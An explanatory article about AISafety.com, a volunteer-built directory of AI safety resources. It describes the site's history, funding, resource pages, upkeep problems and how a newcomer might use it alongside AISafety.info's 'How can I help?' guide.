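# AISafety.com: a directory for people who want to work on or support AI safety

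## What AISafety.com is and who runs it

AISafety.com is a free online directory of resources for people who want to work on AI safety or support it. Other people or organisations run most of these resources, and each listing gives a short description and a link. In February 2026, the site's homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, linked to lists of events and training programmes, communities, self-study courses, jobs, newsletters and podcasts, funders, advisors who offer free calls, and volunteer projects, as well as a map of the field's organisations and a guide to donating. In *New homepage for AI safety resources*, the team describes its audience as people relatively new to AI safety. That fits most of the lists, though the list of funders is of little use to anyone who doesn't yet have a project to fund.

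AI safety is work to prevent harm from advanced AI. Some people use the term for everything from biased hiring software to self-driving car crashes, but the team behind AISafety.com uses it more narrowly and focuses on the risk of human extinction. The fear is that companies will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to make them reliably do what people intend, and that nobody could then undo a mistake. Some researchers work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intended. Others work on laws, standards and company policy.

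AISafety.com does field-building, which means helping a field grow by recruiting, training, connecting and informing the people in it. It produces no research. Larger organisations do field-building on a larger scale. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* include workshops, competitions, social events and fellowships. A directory costs less to run than these projects, but it helps less directly because it can only list courses and jobs that already exist.

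### From a domain name to a directory

Søren Elverlin, a software developer in Denmark, bought the AISafety.com domain in 2017, seven years before the directory opened. His biography is on the site's team page, *About us*, in a preview build from April 2026. In 2014 he read the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning and AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and set out to check whether the risk from AI was real. He founded the group AI Safety Danmark in 2016, and he runs a reading group that has met more than 300 times.

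AISafety.com was first the name of a company. In *Retrospective*, Elverlin (2023) describes starting AISafety.com A/S, a Danish limited company, with three others, including Robert Miles, who also founded the question-and-answer site AISafety.info. They planned to use GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to automate office work for businesses in exchange for data that might be useful for alignment research. Elverlin put in about $55,000 of his own money and drew no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with threats to humanity's long-run survival, added $50,000 in response to an application that put the venture's chance of failing at 60%.

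It did fail. One large company paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary tool, then favoured a competing project by its own staff. Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office. Tests with GPT-4 suggested that the lapses in strategic reasoning the team had hoped to study were limits of an older model. Elverlin stopped in mid-April 2023, after 18 months, and expected the organisation to make "a substantial pivot". The company does not appear in the later directory's credits or the team's biographies, so the only visible links are the domain and Elverlin himself.

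The directory's contents came mostly from Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit and volunteer community that builds shared online tools for the AI safety field. Its volunteers had published a list of communities in October 2022. An illustrated map, aisafety.world, followed in April 2023, the same month Elverlin gave up on the startup. Visitors can hover over an organisation on the map to read a description and click through to its website. An organiser known as plex started the map, and Nonlinear, which supports AI safety projects, paid for it through a bounty, a reward for whoever carried out the idea. AED also built a website on top of AI Safety Support's database of training programmes and maintained a list of funders.

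These tools had begun to spread across separate websites before the directory opened. In a fundraising appeal, Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED, 2024) listed ten projects of its own and five partner projects, many with their own web address. Two of the fifteen dealt with events, and two others were indexes of groups to join. One further site, an overview of organisations for aspiring researchers, had been built but not launched because AED had nobody to handle its content.

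Elverlin announced the new AISafety.com on 17 May 2024 in a post written with plex, Bryce Robertson and Melissa Samworth on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussion about AI risk. Elverlin, plex and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AISafety.com* that plenty of resources existed, but that the team often heard from people who had trouble finding the right ones. They gave no survey or figures, but AED's own catalogue is fair evidence of the problem, since a newcomer would have needed to know several web addresses just to use the lists that one volunteer community kept.

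They proposed a "list-of-lists", a single site where community members would maintain all of these resources. Most of its parts already existed and came mainly from AED and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems.

| Part of the site in May 2024 | Origin |
|---|---|
| Communities | AED's list of October 2022 |
| Map of the field | AED's map of April 2023 |
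| Events and training programmes | AED's training site, with its database from AI Safety Support |
| Funders | AED's Future Funding List |
| Volunteer projects | AED's list of ecosystem projects |
| Jobs | The 80,000 Hours job board |
| Introductory video | An 80,000 Hours video, adapted with permission |
| Reading guide | AISafety.info, by the developer Peter Hozák |

Courses are the only kind of resource in the announcement not credited to an earlier source. So the new work was mainly design and assembly, plus a commitment to keep the whole collection current. According to the announcement, the site was also meant to be an entry point from which complete newcomers could move towards understanding the problem and contributing.

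### The team and its money

The launch credits list Elverlin as project owner and funder, Samworth as designer and front-end developer, Robertson for quality checks and resources, and a developer called nemo as back-end lead. They also list eighteen more volunteers, including plex. The core team was much the same two years later, in the April 2026 build of *About us*. Elverlin is project lead and still works on the back end, Robertson is project manager, and Samworth handles product design and the front end. Robertson closed his video agency to work on AI safety full time after GPT-4 came out in 2023. plex is listed as "Founder, advisor", but the biography, which might explain what plex founded, was still filler text.

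The core team works with more than 30 volunteers, who tend to join for a particular project, usually in development, design or user research. The core team and some volunteers meet once a year for a hackathon, a short period of intensive work on the site, according to *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*.

"Volunteer-run" was a reasonable description of AISafety.com in 2024, but it now has two paid employees, one full-time and one part-time, which the team counts as 1.25 employees. Robertson is presumably the full-time employee, though *About us* doesn't name either one. Volunteers still far outnumber staff, but the staff's share of the hours could be much larger than their share of the headcount, because they work all year while volunteers come and go with projects.

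Elverlin paid for most of the launch version himself, and he and his co-authors wrote that they did not accept donations. However, Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) seeks donations for design, content and development on an undated page, *AISafety.com Fundraiser*, whose counter shows $0. AED's general appeal in 2024 raised $13,965. AED had funded itself for most of its history and wanted the money so that some of its volunteers could take on full-time roles.

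Steady funding came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant organisation. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 for AED, nearly all of it on the main panel's advice, out of $34.33 million recommended in total.

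The team says it receives about $100,000 a year from the fund, which covers the two salaries and costs such as hosting. That roughly matches the 2025 grant, although the grant is for AED's general support and does not mention the website specifically. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) does not list AED, so the yearly figure may describe a fairly short history.

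Dependence on a single funder matters a little more for AISafety.com than for most projects because the site lists funders. The February 2026 homepage featured one grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as the best choice for medium to large projects. Nothing suggests that the fund asked for this, and a grantmaker of its size would belong on any such list. Still, visitors who follow the suggestion ought to know that the same fund pays the site's salaries. The team discloses the funding on *About us*, where it also states that the two paid members make decisions based solely on what they expect to do the most good.

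The team calls itself a small nonprofit, which seems to mean a project inside a charity rather than a charity of its own. The 2025 grant went to Ashgro Inc., an American public charity that acts as AED's fiscal sponsor. According to Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, some grantmakers give only to registered public charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive, so the sponsor receives the money on a project's behalf. Ashgro also handles accounting and staff administration. A separate charity would mean a lot of paperwork for a team with 1.25 employees.

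### AED and AISafety.info

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED)'s 2024 appeal lists AISafety.com as a "close partner project" that was still "being rebuilt", so the appeal was written before the site's launch in May. A later description lists the finished site first among AED's own "key projects". AED therefore took the site in as its own after first being a partner.

The directory is now effectively AED's main product. Robertson, the site's project manager, lists leading AED as his occupation on his forum profile, and the grant that appears to pay for the site is in AED's name. AED's list of key projects has shrunk to four. It no longer includes the separate map, communities list and training site, presumably because AISafety.com has absorbed them. The directory's project lead is Elverlin, who came to it from outside AED.

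AISafety.info, a separate website with a similar name, answers questions about AI safety through written articles and a chatbot, while AISafety.com lists things to join, read or apply for. Rob Miles, Elverlin's former colleague at the startup, founded AISafety.info, which is also known as Stampy. It hosts the "How can I help?" guide to ways of contributing.

The last item on AISafety.com's homepage links to AISafety.info for visitors who want to learn what AI safety is and why it matters. The footer of AISafety.info names AISafety.com and AED as partner projects. AED, however, counts AISafety.info among its own key projects. The two groups overlap, since Ashgro sponsors both and its website quotes plex as coordinator of AISafety.info. Their grants are separate, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round recommended $47,000 for AISafety.info alone, a year before AED's $91,000.

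## The resource pages and how they are kept up to date

By April 2026, AISafety.com had eleven resource pages. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) lists all eleven and announces the newest, a toolkit for founders. Ten of the pages hold listings with labelled fields, while the donation guide gives advice in continuous prose.

| Page | What it covers | Fields on each listing |
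|---|---|---|
| Self-study | Courses, textbooks and reading lists | Category, creator |
| Communities | Local and online groups | Platform, activity level, focus |
| Events and training | Upcoming events and programmes | Date and place; since mid-2026 also entry bar and cost or stipend |
| Funders | Grantmakers, investors and incubators | Type, whether accepting applications |
| Field map | Organisations, programmes and projects | Category |
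| Advisors | People and groups offering free calls | Focus, status |
| Media channels | Newsletters, podcasts, books and the like | Type |
| Volunteer projects | Field-building projects that want help | Contact, status |
| Jobs | Open positions | Skill set, location, minimum experience, role type, posting date |
| Donation guide | Advice for donors | None |
| Founder toolkit | Help with starting an organisation | Type |

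### What the pages list

*Self-study* has 24 entries, from a 75-minute introduction by Google DeepMind to a PhD-level survey of machine learning safety. Fifteen are labeled "technical alignment" and only four are labeled "governance".

The media channels page opened in March 2025 as "Stay Informed". *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* (Robertson, 2025) explained that many newcomers want to learn through a particular format, such as books or videos. A year later, *Media channels* had more than 70 entries, including eleven books and the site's own two newsletters, one on events and one on funding.

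The events page combines two of the older sites, one for training and one for events. *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs* announced that the team had also merged the two sites' mailing lists into one weekly email. In April 2026 the page was still basically a set of tables embedded from Airtable, an online database service. By August, according to *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, the team had split the page in two and added a permanent list of recurring programmes, which helps people who missed this year's deadline plan for the next one.

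The communities page begins with an interactive map of in-person groups, which had more than 100 entries when Robertson announced it in May 2025. A searchable list below the map also covers online groups. *In-person AI safety communities* lists groups ranging from a monthly study group in Tokyo to large Discord chat servers. The activity level is probably the most useful field, because an invitation link doesn't show whether people still use a server. The focus field separates groups that are mainly about AI safety from those that only touch on it, such as general effective altruism groups, which belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

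The field map has the widest scope. The current version, which replaced the 2023 illustrated map in April 2025, divides the field into 16 categories, each with its own area of the drawing. Five cover research or analysis (conceptual research, empirical research, forecasting, governance and strategy). Four cover support for people and projects (funding, career support, research support, training and education), and four cover media (blogs, newsletters, podcasts, video). The last three are advocacy, general resources and capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful).

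OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek all appear under capabilities research, so being on the map is not an endorsement. OpenAI's entry includes a note that roughly half of its safety researchers left during 2024. An organisation can belong to several categories. The same data is in a searchable list below the map. A "graveyard" lists discontinued projects, so people with a new idea can check whether someone has already tried it.

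The *Advisors* page had 22 entries in March 2026, three of which were inactive. Most advisors discuss careers and ways to contribute, but four offer something narrower, such as help with grant paperwork or European data protection law. Elverlin is one of the advisors. Anyone in the field can register through a form to offer calls.

The *Volunteer projects* list grew out of an older database of effective altruism projects. Robertson has said that his team maintains the AI safety part and that, to his knowledge, nobody maintains the rest. In March 2026 the list had 38 entries, of which 18 were active, four were on pause, and 16 were "seeking owner", meaning they were ideas that needed someone to take charge. Seven of those 16, including a public leaderboard of memes about existential risk, came from the Center for Existential Safety.

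The *Donation guide* sorts its advice by how much money and time a donor has. It recommends that someone with up to $1,000 and less than an hour give to a fund, such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and let experienced grantmakers choose where the money goes. Donors with more time can look for projects themselves or enter a donor lottery for the chance to direct a much larger sum.

Robertson and his co-authors built the founder toolkit because they think a shortage of organisations is holding AI safety back. They credit the idea largely to Ryan Kidd of the research training programme MATS, who kept sending the same links to potential founders. In March 2026, the *Founder Toolkit* had 28 entries: ten venture capital investors, eight incubators, seven fiscal sponsors and three articles or tools.

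### Jobs come from 80,000 Hours

The jobs page is a filtered subset of the 80,000 Hours job board and updates automatically. Its listings have more fields than those on any other page. The team doesn't have to look for vacancies, but it can only choose from jobs the board has already selected.

That selection involves some contested judgements. 80,000 Hours lists only safety, policy and security roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It used to include OpenAI roles less closely connected to safety, but stopped when its confidence in the company fell. People in the field disagree about whether anyone worried about AI should work at such companies at all. AISafety.com's jobs page follows 80,000 Hours' decisions about which roles to list, so it will change whenever those decisions change.

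### From a suggestion to a listing

Anyone can propose an entry or a correction for the other pages through the "Suggest" buttons or a form. The team also adds material it finds in forum posts and comments. On LessWrong, Robertson often replies to an announcement to say he has added the new group, fund or event to the relevant page. Sometimes he adds it in two places, such as the map and the communities page, or the events page and its newsletter.

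Older material needs checking before it is listed. Robertson found several forum posts with ideas for field-building projects and considered copying the ideas into the list of volunteer projects. Some of the posts were about two years old, so he first wrote to three of the authors to ask whether they would change anything.

Suggestions for whole pages take longer. When a reader proposed a page on AI safety and entrepreneurship, Robertson put the idea on a list of possible future pages and immediately added some of the reader's links to the funders page. The founder toolkit later covered much of the same material.

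### The maintenance schedule

Until about the end of 2024, the team mostly updated the pages when it heard that something had changed. This works badly for a directory because people announce new programmes much more often than they announce that old ones have stopped. Robertson (2025) therefore published a schedule of sweeps, in which someone checks every listing on a page, in *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes*. He described the schedule as a minimum and said that immediate corrections would continue alongside it.

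The table compares the January 2025 schedule with the update labels in a late March 2026 build of the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*.

| Page | Planned checks | Last update, late March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events and training | New entries twice a week; missing dates and changed deadlines every 2 weeks | 1 day earlier |
| Funders | Open or closed status every 2 weeks; full sweep every 3 months | 1 week earlier |
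| Field map | Broken links every month; full sweep every 3 months | 1 day earlier |
| Self-study | Full sweep every 3 months | 2 weeks earlier |
| Communities | Full sweep every 3 months; possibly a request to organisers every 6 months | 2 days earlier |
| Volunteer projects | Full sweep every 3 months; request to owners of active projects every 6 months | 2 days earlier |
| Advisors | Full sweep every 3 months | 1 week earlier |
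| Donation guide | Broken links every 3 months; full review every 6 months | 9 months earlier |
| Jobs | Automatic | Same day |
| Media channels | None in the schedule, which predates the page | 2 weeks earlier |
| Founder toolkit | None in the schedule, which predates the page | No label on the homepage |

The update intervals roughly follow how fast each kind of information goes out of date. An event listing can become useless once its application deadline passes, while a reading list from last year is usually still worth reading.

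Apart from the donation guide, every page with both a planned interval and a label had changed recently enough to fit the plan. This is decent evidence that the team is still maintaining the pages, but it doesn't prove that the sweeps happen on time. A page can get a new date when someone corrects a single entry, and a sweep that finds no errors might leave the date unchanged.

The schedule is also a lot of work for a small team. Reviewing the status of all 61 entries on the funders page every two weeks means nearly 1,600 checks a year, not counting the other pages.

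### The funders page in March 2026

In the version of *Funding* dated 19 March 2026, 26 of the 61 listings were accepting applications and 35 were not. Of the 26, 24 took applications on a rolling basis. The other two, both programmes of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, had closing dates in May.

An applicant working from a bare list of 61 funders would have found that more than half were closed, possibly after spending hours on each funder's website. Adding another 20 closed funders would make the page longer without helping applicants. A funder that opened last week could matter a great deal to them, especially if it closes next month.

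Some of the 26 open listings may not suit a researcher who wants a grant, though. Five are labelled only "venture capitalist", so they mostly suit people founding companies. Two more are incubators, and another two fund journalism or digital media. Some of the remaining 17 have narrow conditions. The Vista Institute for AI Policy, for example, sponsors students and recent graduates.

Funders with the same "yes" label also differ in how they take applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is marked "yes" for rolling applications, but according to its description, this applies to its smaller Speculation Grants, while the main round runs once a year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in existential risk reduction, is also marked "yes", even though it finds most of its grantees itself.

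"No" is even less precise, because it covers both funds that are between rounds and some that have probably closed permanently, such as Lightspeed Grants, which has been inactive since its 2023 round. Only the descriptions give applicants any hint of which funds are worth checking again.

As of March 2026, the listings didn't show each funder's approval rate. One reader had asked the team to add it, because people with financial responsibilities want some idea of their chances before they leave a job. Robertson recorded the request but wondered whether low rates would put people off. I think the reader was right, since people who would give up on seeing the true rate are probably the ones who most need to know it.

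### Where upkeep fails

The pages can contradict each other. On 19 March 2026, the funders page listed GiveWiki, a website where donors could find and assess charities, as "No longer active". Five days later, the list of volunteer projects still described it as active and looking for people to help it grow. The donation guide also recommended it, along with the Nonlinear Network, which, according to the funders page, had not held a funding round since 2024.

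So somebody on the team knew that GiveWiki had stopped, but the team corrected only one of the three pages. Robertson's post refers to a separate database for each resource, which would explain why a change to one page doesn't carry over to the others. The donation guide had also not been updated since 12 June 2025, despite the plan to review it every six months. The more frequent check for broken links might not have caught the problem, because a defunct project's website can stay online for years.

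The founder toolkit, dated 24 March, similarly has no field showing whether the incubators and investors it lists are open to applications. A founder who starts there could easily spend time reading about programmes that are closed. All eight incubators and ten investors also appear on the funders page, where nine of the 18 were closed on 19 March and only two of the incubators were open. The team already has this information and would only need to show it in the toolkit too.

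Some checks depend on replies from other people. The team is scheduled to ask the owners of active volunteer projects for news every six months, but owners who have lost interest are the least likely to reply. If the team keeps a project's "active" label until it hears otherwise, abandoned projects will tend to stay on the list. The team could easily fix this by marking a project as unconfirmed after one or two unanswered requests.

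It is also hard to tell why an entry is listed. The pages state their themes but not the standard that a course, community or advisor has to meet. The team has invited people to review advisors to influence which ones it includes and how it ranks them, but it still gives no minimum standard. The lack of a stated standard matters more because the team lists several of its own resources, including a self-study guide by AED and Elverlin's advice calls. These may well deserve their places, but a newcomer has no way to check.

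## How a visitor finds a suitable next step

Visitors to AISafety.com mostly choose a next step for themselves by browsing the homepage and filtering the lists. The partner site AISafety.info has a branching guide, "How can I help?", which uses questions to narrow the options. Anyone still unsure can book a free call with an advisor.

A visitor might be a software engineer with no background in machine learning. Nearly all current AI systems use machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, so it isn't obvious how far her skills would carry over to AI safety work. She may want a new job, or just something useful to do at weekends.

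### Choosing from the homepage

The team announced a redesigned homepage in *New homepage for AI safety resources*, posted on LessWrong on 5 November 2025. They wrote that the old version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". They wanted the new one to direct people to the most relevant pages without overwhelming them, so that more would take further steps into the field.

User research had also found that many regular users knew about only one or two of the ten resource pages the site then had. When the team showed them the others, they often found them useful. The redesign therefore made the pages easier to see in the top navigation bar.

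The team gave no numbers, and people may be polite about a page when its makers show it to them. They have less reason to pretend they had never seen it, so the finding about awareness is probably sound. But that finding concerns regular users, while the redesign was mainly for newcomers, who could easily see all ten options and still not know which one they need.

The homepage now presents most of the pages as things to do, such as joining a community or finding a job. In a spring 2026 preview build of *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, five of the ten pages also had a recommended pick.

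| Page | Recommended pick | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Events and training | Technical AI Safety Conference, Oxford, May 2026 | Free, and no experience needed |
| Communities | AI Alignment Slack, a group chat with thousands of members | "Largest real-time community" |
| Self-study | Technical and governance courses by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | "Standard intro course" |
| Funders | Survival and Flourishing Fund | "Best for medium to large projects" |
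| Volunteer projects | AI Safety Feed, a stream of posts and research | None beyond "Featured project" |

The course and the Slack group are reasonable defaults for almost any newcomer, including the engineer. The funding pick would be wrong for her, but it is labelled as being for larger projects. If she wanted a few months' income while she retrained, she would need a funder that supports individuals, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which the March 2026 version of *Funding* listed as open to applications. She might also need to look beyond the usual grantmakers, because one programme of career-transition funding moved to BlueDot Impact in September 2026, according to the funding platform Manifund.

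The featured volunteer project is a weaker choice. Its entry in *Volunteer projects* describes the feed but not the help the project needs. Other projects on that page are explicitly looking for developers, and any of them would give an engineer a clearer first task.

### What the filters can and can't do

Visitors who want more than a single pick can narrow down some of the longer lists. The funders page appears to have filters for type of recipient, type of funder and whether applications are open. The recipient filter is especially useful because the listings don't show recipient type in a separate field. Without the filter, the engineer would have to read each description to find out which funders support individuals.

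Filtering by topic helps her less. On *Self-study*, choosing "technical alignment" would still leave more than half of the list. The remaining entries include Stanford AI Alignment's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, a step-by-step guide that starts from scratch, and a maths-heavy reading list on a single research agenda. Entries aren't labelled by difficulty, so she has to work out from the descriptions which ones she could follow.

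In summer 2026, the team partly fixed the same problem for training programmes by adding an entry bar that shows how much experience applicants need. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* announced the change. The entry bar could save the engineer from spending an evening applying to a programme that only takes people with research experience.

On the jobs page, the "software engineering" label covers a wide range of work. A preview build of *Jobs* had 20 entries with that label posted between 19 February and 5 March 2026. Twelve of them also listed research as a skill, and only four listed software engineering alone:

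- a place on ARENA, a training course in London for people who want to do technical alignment work
- a part-time developer role at Effective Altruism Hong Kong
- a data engineering job at the Forecasting Research Institute
- a senior full-stack job at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company

The build also included jobs in malaria prevention and plant-based food, which the live page may filter out. Even so, an engineer who saw 20 results would be wrong to assume that she was qualified for most of them. Her best match is probably the ARENA place, which isn't a job.

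When the team announced the redesign, it was considering a chatbot that would direct people to specific resources based on their goals, skills and location. It doesn't seem to have built one. The spring 2026 homepage has no sign of a chatbot, the summer update on events and training doesn't mention one, and none of Robertson's forum posts up to November 2026 announces one. AISafety.info, a separate site, has a chatbot, but it isn't a tool for matching people with listings.

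### The questions in the "How can I help?" guide

Volunteers at AISafety.info wrote the guide after news coverage of AI risk led many more people to ask what they could do. Organisations that gave personal advice, including 80,000 Hours, were getting overwhelmed. A written guide could cover the common cases, and readers would click through a series of choices to find the answer for their situation.

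AISafety.info's *How can I help?* is the starting page. It advises everyone to get in touch with other people interested in AI safety and to start reading about whichever parts of the problem interest them. It suggests the AI Alignment Slack, which AISafety.com also recommends, as a default for readers who don't know which group to join.

Readers then choose between making AI safety a major focus and helping in ways that take less commitment. The writers want readers to consider whether they are in a good enough state financially, psychologically and physically before taking a big step. They compare this to putting on your own oxygen mask first. AISafety.com's homepage has no such check, and a visitor who clicks "Find a job" goes straight to the vacancies. The engineer ought to consider whether she is ready before she gives up a steady salary for a field where the next job may take a long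 time to find.

The branch for smaller commitments leads to AISafety.info's *What are some simple things I can do to contribute*. Its suggestions include taking a course, joining a local group, donating, helping to edit the site's articles, writing to local politicians and joining a protest group such as PauseAI. There is a shorter list for people who feel overwhelmed. People who don't know where to start can book a "navigation call" with AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation that helps newcomers to the field.

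Readers who want to make AI safety a major focus then choose a kind of work. The answers become more specific here, with separate ones for software engineering and machine learning programming, for example. The starting page also has routes for people who only want to volunteer or donate, so they can skip the career questions.

Several answers on AISafety.info direct readers to AISafety.com. *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* begins with links to the directory's list of courses and its list of events and training programmes, which gives current application dates. The first suggestion in *How can I contribute to AI safety as a volunteer?* is to browse AISafety.com's volunteer projects. Keeping the listings separate from the advice makes sense, because advice about how to choose a programme stays useful for longer than a list of deadlines.

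The guide is less reliable where it duplicates the directory. Its answer on training programmes links to AISafety.com but then adds its own list, which still calls the research programme MATS by an older name, "SERI MATS". This is a minor error, but it suggests that nobody has checked the entry recently, and a reader can't tell whether the programme's length or format has changed too.

A branching guide also depends on readers picking the right branch. If the engineer clicks on software engineering because that is her current job, the advice she gets gives her no reason to look at policy or operations, which might interest her just as much. On AISafety.com she would at least see policy and operations vacancies in the same list, under a note that many roles don't require technical skills.

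### The answer for software engineers

AISafety.info's *How can I work toward AI alignment as a software engineer?* begins by warning that these jobs tend to attract a lot of applicants, because many people interested in alignment are software engineers. Some of the jobs could do a lot to reduce the risk from AI, but readers shouldn't be surprised if one is hard to get.

The engineer could build skills by taking a course such as fast.ai, which teaches practical machine learning, by talking to people at conferences, or by working in industry as a machine learning engineer, as long as that work definitely doesn't help to make AI more capable. To get hired, she should show what she can do through projects. For example, she could pick a company, learn the tools it uses and build something that would have been useful to it recently. The writers also favour applying early, since an applicant learns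 how the hiring process works and can try again later.

If she doesn't get a job in the field, or doesn't want one, she can volunteer in her free time or earn to give, which means keeping a well-paid job and donating part of the income. The writers think earning to give is especially valuable for donors who personally know good people without funding, but a newcomer probably doesn't know any yet.

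Most of this advice has a matching page on AISafety.com.

| Advice on AISafety.info | Page on AISafety.com | What the engineer would find there |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for jobs early | Jobs | Vacancies labelled by skill and minimum experience |
| Learn machine learning | Self-study | ARENA's curriculum and *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* |
| Look for training programmes | Events and training | Deadlines, entry bar, and cost or stipend |
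| Volunteer | Volunteer projects | Projects that need a developer, with a contact for each |
| Earn to give | Donation guide | Advice based on how much money and time she has |
| Talk to someone | Advisors | Free calls |

The suggestion to work in industry is the hardest to follow safely. Someone new to machine learning would struggle to judge whether a job "definitely" doesn't advance AI capabilities, and employers have no reason to describe their work in those terms. AISafety.info's neighbouring answer, *How can I do machine learning programming work to help*, is more pessimistic, saying that a lot of work in this area probably increases existential risk. It also warns people against staying in harmful jobs because of a vague plan to switch to safety later. An engineer who read only the answer for her own profession would miss most of that warning, so a course seems a better first step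 for her than an industry job.

She also may not need to retrain before applying. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, strong software engineers could apply now for roles contributing to empirical research, which tests ideas through experiments, and a machine learning background helps but isn't essential. This is more encouraging than AISafety.info's answer, but both can be true. A job can be open to people without machine learning experience and still attract far more applicants than there are places. Applying while she studies would take some time, but she would learn more about her chances than she can from either page.

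AISafety.info's answer was written in October 2024 or earlier and doesn't appear to have been revised. AI agents have since become able to do software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Applying early and talking to people is probably still good advice, but building something is no longer a good way to impress an employer, at least if the project is small, because the employer could now get a similar tool from an agent in an afternoon. A project might still show that a visitor has good judgement about what to build or can check an agent's work, but the answer doesn't discuss any of this.

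### Volunteering as a first step

For the engineer, volunteering is a smaller commitment than changing jobs. The guide's page for this, AISafety.info's *Volunteer*, includes an account by Mateusz Bagiński, who had some software engineering skills and joined the AISafety.info team in September 2022. Over the next year, he volunteered several hours a week when he had time. His work included helping with the site's chatbot and moving its whole database of articles into Google Docs.

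An engineer could find similar work on AISafety.com. In March 2026, the directory needed developers for its own website, AI Safety Quest needed a webmaster, and a Discord chatbot needed someone to take over from its developer. A dataset of alignment research, which AISafety.info's chatbot uses, needed a maintainer. To join a project, she would write to its contact person. She could also go to one of AED's monthly calls, where volunteers can join a project or pitch their own. Another option is to apply to AISafety.com's annual hackathon through a form that takes about five minutes.

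These projects mostly need ordinary web development, so they suit someone without machine learning experience but won't do much to prepare her for a research engineering job. She would meet people in the field and find out whether she likes working with them, which may be more useful to her at this stage. But someone who volunteers mainly to get hired as a researcher could spend a year on websites and make only slight progress toward that goal.

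Volunteers can also let projects down. In an older answer on the subject, AISafety.info asks people to make sure they have the time and motivation to finish whatever they commit to. This matters most for tasks like maintaining the dataset, where a volunteer who loses interest after a month leaves the project no better off than before.

### Talking to an advisor

Suppose the engineer has a mortgage, can't move to London or San Francisco, and worries that an industry job would make AI more dangerous. The directory has information on each of these points, but not on how she should weigh them against each other. An advisor can ask about her circumstances and adjust the advice as they talk.

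AISafety.com's advisors page opened in January 2025. In *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to*, Robertson (2025) explained that many people who want to work on AI safety don't know that calls with advisors exist. He also expected people already in the field to send the link to newcomers. Robertson credits a call with 80,000 Hours with much of his path to his current role. This is one success story, and he now helps run a list of advisors. It shows that a call can matter a great deal, but not how often this happens.

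Many advisors in the March 2026 version of *Advisors* work with a particular group of people. Effective Thesis helps students, Consultants for Impact helps consultants, and Impactful Government Careers helps people who want to work in the British government. Successif, High Impact Professionals and Impact Academy focus on experienced professionals, so they might suit the engineer if she is well into her career. Arkose, which is now inactive, would not have suited her because it advised people who already had machine learning experience.

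80,000 Hours, AI Safety Quest and Probably Good have a broader audience. 80,000 Hours is the only advisor on the page with a note that it doesn't accept all applicants. AISafety.info includes the same warning on its volunteering page, where it recommends booking calls with both 80,000 Hours and AI Safety Quest. Each call takes half an hour to an hour. Applying to both makes sense because the engineer would still have someone to talk to if 80,000 Hours rejected them.

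AISafety.info's page on ways to learn says that the AI Safety Fundamentals courses also turn some people away, and suggests that rejected applicants study the material on their own. Independent study can't replace an advisor call, so a person with an unusual situation may lose more from being turned down by an advisor than by a course.

Some listings take much more than an hour. High Impact Professionals and Impact Academy offer individual conversations as part of longer programmes, and Magnify Mentoring pairs people with a mentor for a series of meetings. The page lists all its entries as "free guidance calls", so visitors have to read the descriptions to see what each one involves.

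An advisor can also steer someone in the wrong direction, and this is harder to notice in a conversation than on a list, where the alternatives are visible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, advises people who want to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, a narrower goal than AI safety in general. That is clear from its listing, but other advisors may have strong views that aren't clear from theirs. It's also easy to become an advisor. Yanni Kyriacos commented on Robertson's announcement, saying he was happy to talk to people from Australia and New Zealand, and two days later Robertson offered to arrange a listing. This is a quick way to cover a region that had few options, but it leaves people more responsible for judging the advice they get.

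The engineer could reduce that risk by speaking to two advisors from different organisations and comparing their suggestions. She would also get more from each call if she brought a few listings she was considering. The advisor could then spend the time discussing her savings, her location and her doubts about industry jobs, which no filter covers.

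## How the site has been received and what is known of its effect

Most people who have commented publicly on AISafety.com like it, and several organisations send newcomers there. Its effect is harder to judge, because the team has published no figures on how many of those newcomers went on to do anything useful. The clearest evidence that the site changed what somebody did is one reader's small donation.

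### What users wrote

When the directory opened in May 2024, the team asked readers how likely they were to use it within a year and how likely they were to send it to someone. One LessWrong user didn't expect to use it much, because they already knew many of the resources, but put the chance of recommending it at 90%. Nobody recorded whether this forecast came true. The gap between the two answers makes sense for a site aimed at beginners, since people who know enough to judge the lists mostly don't need them. Newcomers who need the lists rarely comment on these forums.

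The same user complained that the grey text strained their eyes, that visitors had to scroll down the homepage to find the menu, and that nothing at the top explained who had made the site or why. They also thought people might expect the reading guide to be a dense 200-page PDF and not open it. Another commenter found that the introductory video ended abruptly, without explaining how AISafety.com planned to help.

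The team later addressed the first three complaints, though perhaps not because of this comment. It made the text brighter. In the November 2025 redesign, it moved the resource pages into the top navigation bar, citing its own user research. The *About us* page now names the core team and its funder.

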